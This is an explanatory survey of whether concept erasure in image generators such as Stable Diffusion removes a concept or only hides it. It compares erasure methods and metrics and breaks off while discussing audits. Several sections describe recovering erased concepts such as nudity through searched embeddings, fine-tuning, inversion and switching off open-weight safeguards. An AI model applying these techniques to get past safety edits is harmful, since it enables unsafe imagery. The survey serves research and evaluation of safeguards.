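# Can harmful visual concepts be removed from image generators, or only hidden?

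## How an image generator learns a concept, and what removing one would mean

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or Flux, turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on captioned pictures, mostly from the web. *Safe Latent Diffusion*, by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, puts the first training set of Stable Diffusion at over 2.32 billion English image–text pairs, too many for people to look through by hand. Web collections of this size include pornography and violence, and a model trained on them can usually draw both.

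Developers can respond by changing the model itself in two ways. Data filtering removes images of a concept from the training set before training. Concept erasure alters a finished model so that it no longer draws the concept. "Concept" here means anything a viewer can recognise in a picture and name, such as a dog, Van Gogh's style, a particular actor, nudity or a kind of violence. Researchers disagree about whether these methods can remove a model's ability to draw a concept or only make that ability harder to reach.

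### From noise to picture

A typical generator has a text encoder, which converts the prompt into lists of numbers (roughly one list per word), and a denoising network, which draws the image. Many models also have an autoencoder, which converts between full-size pictures and a compressed form that takes less computation to process. Each of these parts is made up of parameters, which are numbers set during training. In the mid-sized model trained for the experiments in *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), the denoising network alone has 1.2 billion parameters.

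Training works by spoiling pictures. The training program takes a picture, adds a random amount of noise to it, feeds the noisy version and the caption to the network, and has the network estimate the noise. The aim is to make the average of this error as small as possible:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²

Here ε is the noise the program added, x_t is the noisy picture at noise level t, c is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, with parameters θ. After each batch of pictures, the program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly. The network can only estimate the noise in a very noisy picture of a dog if its parameters reflect in some way what dogs look like. "Learning a concept" here means only that the parameters come to reflect what the concept looks like.

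To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate. This repeats, commonly about fifty times, until a clean picture is left. The early steps set the layout and the later ones fill in detail.

Many newer models, including the one in *No Safe Dose*, are flow models. According to *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025), these are close relatives of diffusion models in which the network learns a direction of travel for every point between noise and picture, and generation follows those directions. Inside the network, transformers (the architecture behind chatbots) have largely replaced the older U-Net, according to *ConceptAttention* (2025). Visual autoregressive models, a separate family, predict a coarse version of the picture, then add finer and finer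 layers.

In many models, the words of the prompt influence the picture through cross-attention. The network computes a list of numbers, called a query, for each small patch of the unfinished picture, and two lists, a key and a value, for each word of the prompt. It compares a patch's query with every key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted mixture of values to the patch. In a picture of a ball on a lawn, the patches at the bottom will get most of their mixture from "lawn", and a few in the middle will get most of theirs from "ball". *ConceptAttention* notes that maps of these weights can be used to predict where in the picture an object will be. Flux and some other models instead put words and patches through one shared attention layer, but the same principle applies.

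### Guidance

One more step pushes the picture towards the prompt. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) proposed training a model to make two predictions, one with the text and one without, and combining them during generation. In practice the training program simply drops the caption now and then. At each step of drawing, the program then computes

guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional)

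where s is the guidance scale. Suppose the picture had only two numbers in it. Without the prompt the network predicts noise of (0.2, 0.5); with the prompt it predicts (0.6, 0.4). The difference is (0.4, −0.1). At a scale of 5 the guided prediction is (0.2 + 2.0, 0.5 − 0.5), which is (2.2, 0.0). At a scale of 1 the formula returns the conditional prediction unchanged, and at 0 the prompt has no effect at all. So a scale of 5 goes well past what the network predicted for the prompt, in the direction that the prompt indicated. Schramowski and colleagues give 20 as the usual upper limit.

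The same arithmetic can push a picture away from something. Safe Latent Diffusion, a technique introduced by Schramowski and colleagues, has the network make a further prediction for a written list of unwanted content, and moves the picture away from that prediction wherever the prompt would lead towards it. This is a clear case of hiding, because the model's parameters don't change and the technique works only if the model can already represent what it steers away from. Schramowski and colleagues make this point too, and advise against stripping all such material from the training data. Much of the disagreement is about whether erasure methods, which do change parameters, do more than make this steering permanent.

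### Where a concept sits

Training adjusts all of an image generator's parameters using all the training pictures, and each parameter affects how the model draws many things. The model therefore has no separate file for each concept that a developer could delete.

Some concepts are more concentrated than others. Zarei and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept (for example, "Albert Einstein" and a neutral stand-in) and measured how much the concept's words contributed to the picture in each block, or group of layers, of three transformer models. They then fed the neutral prompt to the highest-scoring blocks and the original prompt to the rest, to see whether the concept vanished. In PixArt-α, doing this to four blocks suppressed the styles of about 80% of the artists they tried. Picasso's style usually took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's around twelve. In Flux,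 famous places, celebrities and copyrighted characters were fairly concentrated, while animals were much more spread out.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, found that concepts in the coarse-to-fine generators were also not confined to a single layer. They took hold at certain coarse stages and at scattered positions in the picture. In one model, Infinity-8B, swapping in neutral text at the top 5% of these sites cut nudity detections from 211 to 55 over a standard set of 4,703 prompts.

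Both swaps withhold a word from part of the network, so they show where the word enters the image-generation process. They leave every parameter unchanged, including any that would produce the same content in response to a different signal. The experiments can therefore show where "Van Gogh" enters the process without showing where the network stores his brushwork, if it is stored in one place.

### Drawing what was never in the training set

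Filtering may not avoid this difficulty. An image model cannot store what it was never given, but it can compose, which means drawing a combination that never occurred in training from parts that occurred separately.

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) trained models on just three kinds of image: large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. It then tested them on small blue circles, which they had never been given. Early in training, the models drew whichever familiar class was closest. Later, models in several of the training runs drew small blue circles almost without error. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) offers an explanation of why the change can look sudden: a combination needs all its parts to be right at once, so their success rates multiply. If three parts each come out right 70% of the time, the whole comes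 out right about 34% of the time (0.7³). If each part comes out right 95% of the time, the whole does so about 86% of the time.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured some of the limits of composition using simple shapes. The number of different combinations in the training set mattered more than the number of pictures. With about 15,000 images in every case, accuracy on unseen pairs of shape and colour was near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours, and 100% once it had appeared in six or more. The models filled in gaps in the training data well but could barely go beyond its range. Those trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels could produce circles with a radius of 24 pixels but failed from 27 upwards.

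Captions also affect whether a model learns to separate concepts. When Park and colleagues hid the word "red" in the captions of red triangles, the models came to treat redness as part of being a triangle and could no longer draw a blue one. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) tested unseen combinations of gender, hair colour and smile in faces, and likewise links success to complete information about these attributes during training. It also reports that models predicting continuous values, as diffusion models do, combine concepts better than models predicting discrete codes.

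Circles and smiles are very different from abusive imagery, so the rates measured for them shouldn't be applied to it. But a filter that catches every picture of a harmful scene may still leave all of the scene's elements in the training set, and a model could combine them. Friedrich and colleagues suspect this is why their models still produced some unsafe pictures after they had filtered out every image their classifier flagged.

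### Three places to intervene

A developer who wants to stop an image generator from producing certain pictures can change the training data, the trained parameters, or the system around the model.

Acting on the data means filtering it. But developers often use a text encoder that someone else has already trained on other data, and leave it unchanged. Schramowski and colleagues point out that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered sexual material from the diffusion model's training data but not from the text encoder's. A system described as "trained on clean data" may therefore include parts that were not.

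Acting on the parameters means erasure, and it is much cheaper than training again from nothing.

Outer safeguards block certain prompts or screen finished pictures without changing the model's parameters. Steering methods like Safe Latent Diffusion belong in this group because they also leave the parameters unchanged. How much protection these safeguards give depends on who runs the model. People can use a closed model only through its owner's service, so the owner decides which checks apply. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and choose which checks to keep. Stable Diffusion, for example, came with a classifier that withholds sexual images, but Schramowski and colleagues found a public website generating pictures that this classifier would have withheld, apparently without any restriction.

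### Removed or hidden: a ladder of access

The claim that a model can no longer draw a concept is incomplete unless one also specifies what the person trying is allowed to do. Access to the model can be divided into four levels, each giving more access than the one before.

Tests of whether a concept has been erased fall into four levels, according to how far they intervene in the model. The first level uses ordinary prompts, which any customer can type. The second uses searched inputs: a program tries many inputs, or adjusts the numbers that stand for words, and keeps whatever brings the picture closer to the concept. The third changes internal signals while the model is generating a picture, for instance by giving it a picture that another model has half finished, or by disturbing the steps between noise and picture. The fourth is fine-tuning, further training on a small set of images,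 which changes the model's parameters. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, applied tests from the first three levels to seven erasure methods and found that a method could look thorough on one kind of test and weak on another.

A concept is hidden if the model fails to draw it in one test but succeeds in a stronger one that a model never taught the concept would still fail. It is removed if the model does no better than that never-taught model in any test. The comparison is needed because stronger tests reveal what the model has retained but also give it new information about the concept. Fine-tuning a model on pictures of a thing, for example, shows it what the thing looks like.

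Such a comparison model exists for at least one kind of concept. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on about nine million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art, and paired it with a text encoder trained only on text. They checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand and found some art in 71. Over half of those showed sculptures, and none showed paintings.

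**Ordinary prompts.** A model still produces an image when the prompt names a concept it never learned. Lu and colleagues observe that even a meaningless string of letters yields a coherent picture, and Park and colleagues' models produced the nearest familiar class instead. A model whose concept has been erased behaves in much the same way, so ordinary prompts cannot distinguish it from one that never learned the concept.

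A model that was never taught a concept should fail to produce it from searched inputs, and in one test it did. Ren and colleagues used Van Gogh paintings to search for a "word" that would produce his style. The search worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and failed on the model trained only on photographs. This is good evidence that a search of that strength mostly finds what is already in the model, but it is not a guarantee, because a searched input can itself hold information about the target. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced the technique to give a frozen model a new word from three to five pictures of an object. If the search is powerful enough, the test no longer shows what the model has learned. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an unconstrained search can make even a network with random, untrained parameters reproduce a target picture. A recovery test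 therefore needs a control model that never learned the target.

**Changed internal signals.** The expected result is again failure, or at least a clear drop. One training-free method, which transfers the style of a reference picture inside the network, scored 0.47 for style similarity on Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 on the photograph-only model. The lower score is not negligible, because Stable Diffusion also scored 0.22 when the prompt only named the artist.

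In the toy models of Park and colleagues, changing the internal signals reliably produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps onwards. Before that, none of the methods they tried worked. Ordinary prompts started to work only at about 8,000 steps, and in some runs never did. So a model can have an ability that prompts can't reach even though no one has erased anything, and changing its internal signals does not produce an ability it lacks.

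Fine-tuning can teach a model a style it never learned. Ren and colleagues taught the photograph-only model the styles of 17 painters, using between 9 and 50 paintings per artist. In their user study, 76.2% of participants preferred its imitations to those that Stable Diffusion produced from the artist's name. Bringing back an erased concept by fine-tuning therefore proves very little by itself. A better test is how much less data or training the erased model needs than a model that never learned the concept.

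An art style may be unusually easy to teach from a handful of examples, since photographs already contain plenty of colour, texture and composition. A concept with fewer of its visual elements in the remaining data could be harder to teach this way, but Ren and colleagues did not test one.

### Four measures and their weak points

Nearly all the evidence on erasure and filtering comes in the form of four numbers.

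*Classifier accuracy* is the share of pictures in which an image classifier, a network that labels what a picture shows, finds the concept. After erasure it should be low for the erased concept and stay high for everything else. But the classifier is applied to the whole picture, including any parts the model didn't generate. Lu and colleagues cut a hole in pictures of an erased concept and had the model fill it. For one erasure method, the classifier still found the concept 61.7% of the time, against 77.7% for the unedited model. The filling contained little or nothing meaningful, so the classifier was largely recognising the parts of the picture that the testers had supplied.

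*CLIP score* measures how well a picture fits a piece of text, using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It works for any concept that has a name, but its useful range is narrow. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the unedited model scored about 30 for the concepts in question, and the erased models scored between roughly 20 and 24 when given the concept's name. The score can also change little when a picture changes a lot. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reports that shuffling the pieces of a picture of a church lowered a classifier's score for "church" from 0.99 to about 0.0001, but lowered the CLIP score by only 10%.

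*FID*, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a large batch of generated pictures with a batch of real ones. An older classifier, Inception, reduces each picture to a list of features. FID then compares the averages (μ) and the covariances (Σ) of the two batches:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. Researchers use it, often together with CLIP score, to argue that erasure or filtering has not spoiled pictures it wasn't aimed at. But FID gives one number for a whole batch, so it cannot show which pictures got worse. Sethi and colleagues built their shape tests partly for this reason. FID also relies on Inception, which learned its features from ImageNet's photographs of everyday objects and animals. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) warns that FID can mislead on pictures unlike those, including human faces, and it seems likely to be even less reliable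 on medical scans. FID can also rank two models wrongly, because its bias depends on the number of pictures and differs from model to model.

The *unsafe rate* is the share of pictures that a safety classifier flags on a fixed set of prompts. A common set is I2P, the 4,703 real user prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an unsafe rate of 39% on it. Their strongest steering reduced this to 9%, which is about the rate at which the classifiers flag harmless pictures by mistake, so the measure could not have shown much further improvement. The unsafe rate also depends heavily on the classifier. Four classifiers gave rates from 9.2% to 19.3% for the same model from *No Safe Dose*. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

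A low unsafe rate can be a sign of a broken model. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, one erasure method cut nudity detections in Infinity-8B from 211 to 25, the best result of all. But on ordinary prompts, the model's FID rose from 29 to 171, which indicates worse images, and its CLIP score fell from 31 to 13, which indicates a poorer match to the prompt. It drew less nudity because it had largely stopped following prompts of any kind.

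## The view that a trained model can be edited to lose a concept

Developers often find out what an image generator can draw only after training it. An artist may also object to imitations of her style, or a regulation may change, after training. Researchers who build erasure methods argue that editing the trained model is the most practical response in these cases.

Part of their case is that retraining a model on filtered data takes too much computing power. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). Few developers could repeat that for every complaint. The removal was also incomplete. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, a nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. *Unified Concept Editing in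 Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) adds that filtering can have unintended effects, such as new biases.

The other part concerns open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can switch off its outer safeguards, but a change to the parameters is part of every copy of the edited model. The abstract of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* claims that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The body of the paper makes the weaker claim that users cannot *easily* circumvent it.

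Whether either claim holds depends on what an edit does inside the model. Lu and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. In avoidance, the network can still generate the concept, but prompting it with the concept's name no longer does so. In removal, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the input, so a prompt for the concept produces the nearest thing the network can still generate. Removal should be harder to undo and do more harm to similar concepts, because they share parameters with the target.

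### ESD: training a model against its own guidance

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs no pictures, only the concept's name. Its starting point is a statement about probabilities. If P(x) is the original model's probability of producing picture x, and P(c|x) is the probability that x shows concept c, the edited model should follow

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

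A picture that clearly shows the concept becomes much less likely, and a picture that doesn't show it hardly changes. The number η sets the strength of the edit. Taking logarithms, applying Bayes' rule and using the network's noise predictions in place of the gradients turns this into a training target:

ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η [ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

Here θ* denotes the parameters of a frozen copy of the original model, and θ denotes those of the copy being edited. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, which guidance multiplies by its scale. ESD subtracts this difference instead of adding it as guidance does.

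The two-number picture used earlier to explain guidance illustrates the effect. The original network predicts (0.2, 0.5) without the prompt and (0.6, 0.4) with it, a difference of (0.4, −0.1). With η = 1, the edited network should predict (0.2 − 0.4, 0.5 + 0.1), or (−0.2, 0.6), when given the prompt. Ordinary guidance then enlarges the change. At a scale of 5, the original model's guided prediction was (2.2, 0.0). If the edit leaves the no-prompt prediction alone, the edited model's guided prediction is (−1.8, 1.0), which is on the opposite side of the no-prompt prediction from the original's.

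In each training step, the copy being edited partly generates a picture from the concept's name. The frozen copy makes its two predictions for that unfinished picture, and the program combines them into a target. The program then adjusts the edited copy to reduce the squared distance between that copy's prediction and the target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps per concept.

They also found that the result depends on which parameters the program may adjust. ESD-x adjusts only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters. It removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and left other painters' styles mostly alone. ESD-u adjusts all the other layers of the denoising network, which contribute to a car's appearance whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". It also removed some of Van Gogh's traits from other artists' styles. ESD-u is therefore a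 poor choice for removing a single painter's style but a better one for removing nudity, which often appears when nobody has asked for it.

On the I2P prompts, ESD-u cut the number of pictures flagged for nudity from 796 to 134, well below the 417 from the model trained on filtered data. This is probably the best single result in favor of editing. For styles, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by a given artist. Genuine works averaged 3.85, the unedited model's imitations 3.21 and ESD-x's pictures 1.12. Objects were harder to erase. Across ten classes, a classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. For churches it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the edited model stopped drawing crosses but still drew the buildings.

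There is good reason to suspect avoidance here, because the frozen model's knowledge of the concept supplies the target, and training corrects only the response to the concept's name. A network could meet that target perfectly by learning to steer away from the concept whenever it receives the name, without losing the concept. ESD-u is more plausibly removal than ESD-x, since it changes layers that act under every prompt, but it learns from the same target. Lu and colleagues class both as avoidance.

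### UCE: solving for new weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method of Gandikota and colleagues' second 2023 paper, involves no training. It works on the matrices that turn each word's encoding into the keys and values of cross-attention. For each matrix, it finds the replacement W that minimises

Σ_{i in E} ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_{j in P} ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

E is the list of concepts to edit, P the list of concepts to preserve, and c the encoding of a concept's name. The first sum does the erasing. It asks that each edited name produce the output v*, which is whatever the old matrix produced for some harmless substitute: "art" in place of a painter's name, or an empty prompt in place of "nudity". The second sum protects the listed neighbours by asking that their outputs stay as they were. Because both sums are squares, the best W has an exact formula:

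W = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The formula does not protect words outside its two lists, as a small example shows. Suppose an encoding has two numbers, the matrix returns one, and W_old = (3, 1). The name to erase has the encoding (1, 0), which gives 3, and the edit should change this to 1. A neighbour with the encoding (0.8, 0.6) also gives 3 and should keep that output. The solution, W = (1, 3.67), meets both conditions exactly, but it changes the output for an unlisted word with the encoding (0, 1) from 1 to 3.67.

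*Unified Concept Editing* (Gandikota et al., 2024) reduces this risk by adding one preservation term for each axis of the encoding space. These terms guarantee that the second bracket has an inverse, and they also pull the whole matrix towards its old values. Real encodings have hundreds of numbers, so they have far more room than the example, but the room is still limited. Erasing 100 artists at once lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 31.32 to 30.08. Erasing 500 lowered it to 21.06 and raised FID from 14.49 to 72.40.

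For single objects, UCE did better than ESD-u. Accuracy on the erased class fell to 2.6%, while accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 80%. For nudity, UCE did worse, reducing flagged pictures by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. The ESD paper's own figures amount to an 83% reduction for ESD-u on the same prompts. *PIU* (2026), a study of erasing people's faces, still treats UCE as a standard reference method, partly because it needs no repeated fine-tuning.

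UCE is the clearest case of avoidance among these methods because it gives a name a new meaning but leaves every layer that generates the image unchanged. It also covers only the listed names, and *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports that paraphrases consistently get past edits of this type.

Two later methods build on the same algebra. RECE solves for an encoding that would still produce the concept in the edited model, applies another exact edit that ties this encoding to something harmless, and then repeats both steps. MACE combines an exact edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes small added matrices, so that it can erase many concepts at once.

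### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. It takes pictures of the unwanted concept and adjusts the parameters so that the network gets worse at estimating the noise in them. It doesn't train the network to draw something else in response to the prompt. This is the most direct attempt at removal, because a network that cannot denoise pictures of a thing cannot draw it from any input. It is hard to know when to stop, because the error on those pictures can grow without limit and the parameters involved are also used for other concepts. Of the seven methods Lu and colleagues tested, gradient ascent did the most damage to unrelated concepts, and STEREO (described below) did almost as much.

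Task vectors reach a similar end by a detour. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw *more* of the concept, giving it pictures of the target with empty captions. They recorded how far each parameter had moved and then moved the original parameters the other way:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

θ_edited = θ_original − α τ

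If fine-tuning moves a parameter from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in τ is 0.03. With α = 2, the edit subtracts 0.06 from the original value, giving 0.44. Because the captions used in fine-tuning were empty, the edit is not tied to any name for the concept. This is the main argument that task vectors remove a concept, whereas ESD avoids it.

Pham and colleagues tested the argument on a model small enough to search almost completely. It drew handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers. They erased the digit zero either by fine-tuning the model to draw other digits when asked for a zero or by subtracting a task vector. Then they tried every prompt on a grid, which comes to 390,625 prompts with five possible values for each number. Some of them made the fine-tuned model draw zeros with very high probability. The task-vector model was much less likely to draw a zero, even with the prompt most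 likely to produce one on each grid.

Nobody can search Stable Diffusion's prompts in this way, so the result may not apply to it. The full-sized model also needed a large α for the edit to withstand searched inputs, but a large α harms unrelated pictures. Pham and colleagues therefore chose α by testing it on 100 different inputs that all produced the concept in the original model, and sometimes left parts of the network unedited. They acknowledge that it isn't yet clear when subtracting a task vector works.

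Lu and colleagues found some evidence that these edits differ in kind by gradually increasing the strength of each edit and using CLIP to measure how far the pictures moved from the originals. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures moved away steadily and often settled on one consistent replacement, as we would expect if the edit forced the model to draw the nearest thing it still could. With ESD, the movement levelled off and the replacements varied. Lu and colleagues caution that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent replacement too.

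### STEREO: searching first, then erasing once

Several methods use adversarial training to extend an edit that covers only one name to more inputs. They alternate between finding an input that defeats the edit and editing the model against that input. But according to *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024), every round changes the model again, so harmless pictures get worse as the list of blocked inputs grows.

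STEREO separates searching from erasing. In its first stage, a program erases the concept, searches the space of text encodings for an input that brings it back, erases again with that input included, and repeats. The purpose of this stage is to collect the inputs. The second stage goes back to the original, undamaged model and edits it once, using all of them together. Its training target combines predictions for several prompts:

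ε(x_t) + Σ_j η_j [ε(x_t, p_j) − ε(x_t)]

The weight η_j is positive for content the model should move towards and negative for content it should move away from. A harmless "anchor" concept gets a positive weight, which helps to keep ordinary pictures intact, and the inputs found in the first stage get negative weights.

STEREO uses a formula related to ESD's, so it works by avoidance. But if the inputs it collects cover enough of the ways to produce a concept, avoiding all of them may come close to removal in practice. Lu and colleagues found that STEREO behaved more like gradient ascent than like ESD in most of their tests. *BARRIER* (2026) reports that STEREO cut the rate for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 74.73% to 1.05%, while FID rose from 14.13 to 15.70 and CLIP score fell from 31.33 to 30.23. BARRIER's own method, which involves no adversarial training, reached 3.15%. *SuMa* (2025)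 and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) both report that STEREO's robustness comes with worse results in other pictures.

AdvUnlearn, another adversarially trained method, can edit either the text encoder or the denoising network. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) cites the finding that editing the encoder resists attacks best. This complicates the argument about downloaded models, because the denoising network, which generates the image, is unchanged. The protection lasts only as long as the edited encoder stays attached to it.

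### Newer methods and newer models

Most of these methods were first developed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model with a U-Net and separate cross-attention layers. They need some adaptation to work on flow models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) called ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because that model generates pictures by a different procedure. Others have since adapted ESD. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version that replaces the predicted noise with the network's predicted direction of travel and keeps the subtraction the same.

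*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains the widest recent comparison and introduces a method called CeFlune. The name refers to an analogy with brain scanning, where researchers compare a person's brain activity during a task and at rest. CeFlune compares the activity of each linear module (a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix) when the model draws the concept and when it draws from an empty prompt. It tracks this activity through all the steps of generation, averages it over 60 starting noises, and selects the modules whose activity in the two cases shows no significant correlation. For parachutes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, it selected six modules, which contain about 1% of the model's parameters.

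CeFlune then fine-tunes only the selected modules, using an objective with four parts. The first is ESD's reversed guidance. The second preserves whatever in the prediction is unrelated to the concept's direction, and the third penalises any remaining movement towards the concept. The fourth returns each selected module's activity towards its level under an empty prompt. Because this part acts on the network's internal activity as well as its output, CeFlune arguably goes beyond avoidance, although its output target is still a form of steering.

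Li and colleagues tested six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). They ran or adapted all the methods themselves. Their erasure rate is the share of pictures in which a detector does not find the concept. They measured CLIP score separately, on 200 ordinary captions. The figures below are averages over the six concepts.

| Method | What it acts on | Stable Diffusion 1.4: erasure rate / CLIP | Stable Diffusion 3: erasure rate / CLIP |
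|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 14.17% / 25.75 | 31.42% / 25.37 |
| UCE | Key and value matrices | 68.67% / 25.65 | 35.08% / 25.36 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 86.00% / 24.99 | 95.83% / 21.36 |
| SalUn | Parameters most relevant to the concept | 86.67% / 25.50 | 92.75% / 25.82 |
| ConceptPrune | Single weights, which it switches off | 88.17% / 25.56 | 97.75% / 15.16 |
| RECE | Key and value matrices, repeatedly | 92.00% / 24.34 | – |
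| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 93.50% / 25.25 | – |
| STEREO | Denoising network | 96.33% / 24.74 | – |
| CeFlune | Selected modules | 96.83% / 24.57 | 96.83% / 24.83 |
| SAeUron | Internal features | 100.00% / 14.07 | – |

On the older model, CeFlune and STEREO perform almost equally well. CeFlune's lower CLIP score is due almost entirely to the parachute edit, which scored 19.58. The other five edits averaged 25.57, close to the unedited model's score. CeFlune took 36 minutes to erase parachutes, STEREO 2.7 hours and UCE 1.4 seconds.

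SAeUron's perfect score means very little because the method suppressed nearly everything in this test. It trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the generator's internal signals into separate features, and then suppresses the features tied to the concept. After it had erased Van Gogh's style, the model failed to draw a single recognisable apple, cup, sofa, bicycle or dog. A failure this complete may be partly due to how Li and colleagues set the method up, so it is weak evidence against SAeUron in general.

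The results for Stable Diffusion 3 show that erasure depends heavily on a model's design. UCE barely changed the model, probably because Stable Diffusion 3, like Flux, uses shared attention instead of the separate cross-attention layers UCE was designed to edit. ConceptPrune, which had done little damage to the older model, reached a 97.75% erasure rate by ruining the new one. ESD erased well on average, but its edit for Van Gogh left a CLIP score of only 14.54. SalUn kept ordinary pictures intact but had a somewhat lower erasure rate. CeFlune transferred best to other models, but its erasure rate varied from 93.2% on Flux to 76.8% on Stable Diffusion 2 and 74.6% on Stable Diffusion XL. Its rate also fell when it erased five concepts together on Stable Diffusion 1.4, to 65% for nudity and 67% for churches.

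As a control, Li and colleagues applied the same training to randomly chosen modules. The average erasure rate was still 67.11% when they trained as many modules as CeFlune selects, and 74.47% when they trained about as many parameters. Careful selection clearly helps, but training almost any part of the network can stop it from responding to a concept's name. Erasing a concept by training one part is therefore poor evidence that the concept was stored there.

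Other recent work tries to remove concepts more precisely. SuMa maps the range of encodings that produce a concept onto the range for a closely related one, so that a request for a garbage truck yields a semi-trailer truck. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* reports erasing Mickey Mouse while keeping Donald Duck. In the same comparison, UCE failed to erase Mickey and ESD noticeably changed Donald.

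### How far the rates reach

Nearly all of these rates come from tests with ordinary prompts, the lowest level of access, where the methods are hard to tell apart. Lu and colleagues prompted seven edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the erased concept's name, using ten objects and three art styles. A classifier detected the concept in 4.4% of pictures after UCE, 4.0% after RECE, 3.6% after ESD-x, 2.2% after task vectors, 1.0% after ESD-u, 0.6% after gradient ascent and none after STEREO. UCE only redirects a name, while gradient ascent damages the network's ability to draw the concept at all, yet their rates differ by less than four percentage points. A low rate is therefore consistent with either avoidance or removal.

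The rates also depend on the prompts and the detector. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write their prompts and kept only those for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the concept in all five pictures. Even so, the unedited model scored an "erasure rate" of 14.17% on new pictures. Unedited Stable Diffusion 3 scored 31.42%, perhaps because the team had screened the prompts on a different model. Their nudity detector counted bare feet, bellies and armpits as exposed body parts, which may partly explain why they found nudity in 12.5% of STEREO's pictures while *BARRIER* found it in 1.05%.

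Li and colleagues measured each erasure rate on 200 prompts per concept. Even with no failures in 200 pictures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to prompts like the ones they used. When they attacked the edited models with five recovery tests, the concept came back in an average of 23.69% of attempts for CeFlune, the lowest figure of the nine methods they attacked. Judging by the erasure rates, the best current edits suppress a concept almost completely under the prompts tested, on some models with little damage to ordinary pictures.

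## The view that editing only hides the concept

In 2023, Pham, Marshall and colleagues reported in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* that a learned word embedding could make edited models draw erased concepts again. Such an embedding is a list of numbers, found by a search, that stands in for a word. Later audits have tried other methods, and most argue that if a small change of input or a little further training brings a concept back, the model still had it, and the edit only separated the concept from its name.

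The reasoning is clearest in *PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026), a study of video generators. Xie and colleagues freeze all of an edited model's parameters and search only for one new embedding, guided by a few clips that the unedited model made. Since the parameters don't change, whatever the search recovers must already have been in them. A failed search shows only that the concept withstood that search. Xie and colleagues recovered concepts to some degree after all three kinds of erasure they tested, though the kind that changes parameters held up best. Sometimes a concept was absent from the early frames of a clip and reappeared later, which a check of single frames would miss.

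Their premise is slightly too strong, because an input found by search can itself carry information about the search target. The audits differ widely in how much information their inputs can carry.

### Running a picture backwards

Researchers usually test an edited model by giving it a prompt and random noise and checking the picture it produces. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (CVPR 2025), Rusanovsky and colleagues instead took a picture of the erased concept, with its caption, and ran the generation process in reverse to find the starting noise from which the edited model would produce that picture. They then ran the model forwards from this noise and compared the result with the original. They tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench. The test requires full access to the model's parameters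 and starts from the complete target picture.

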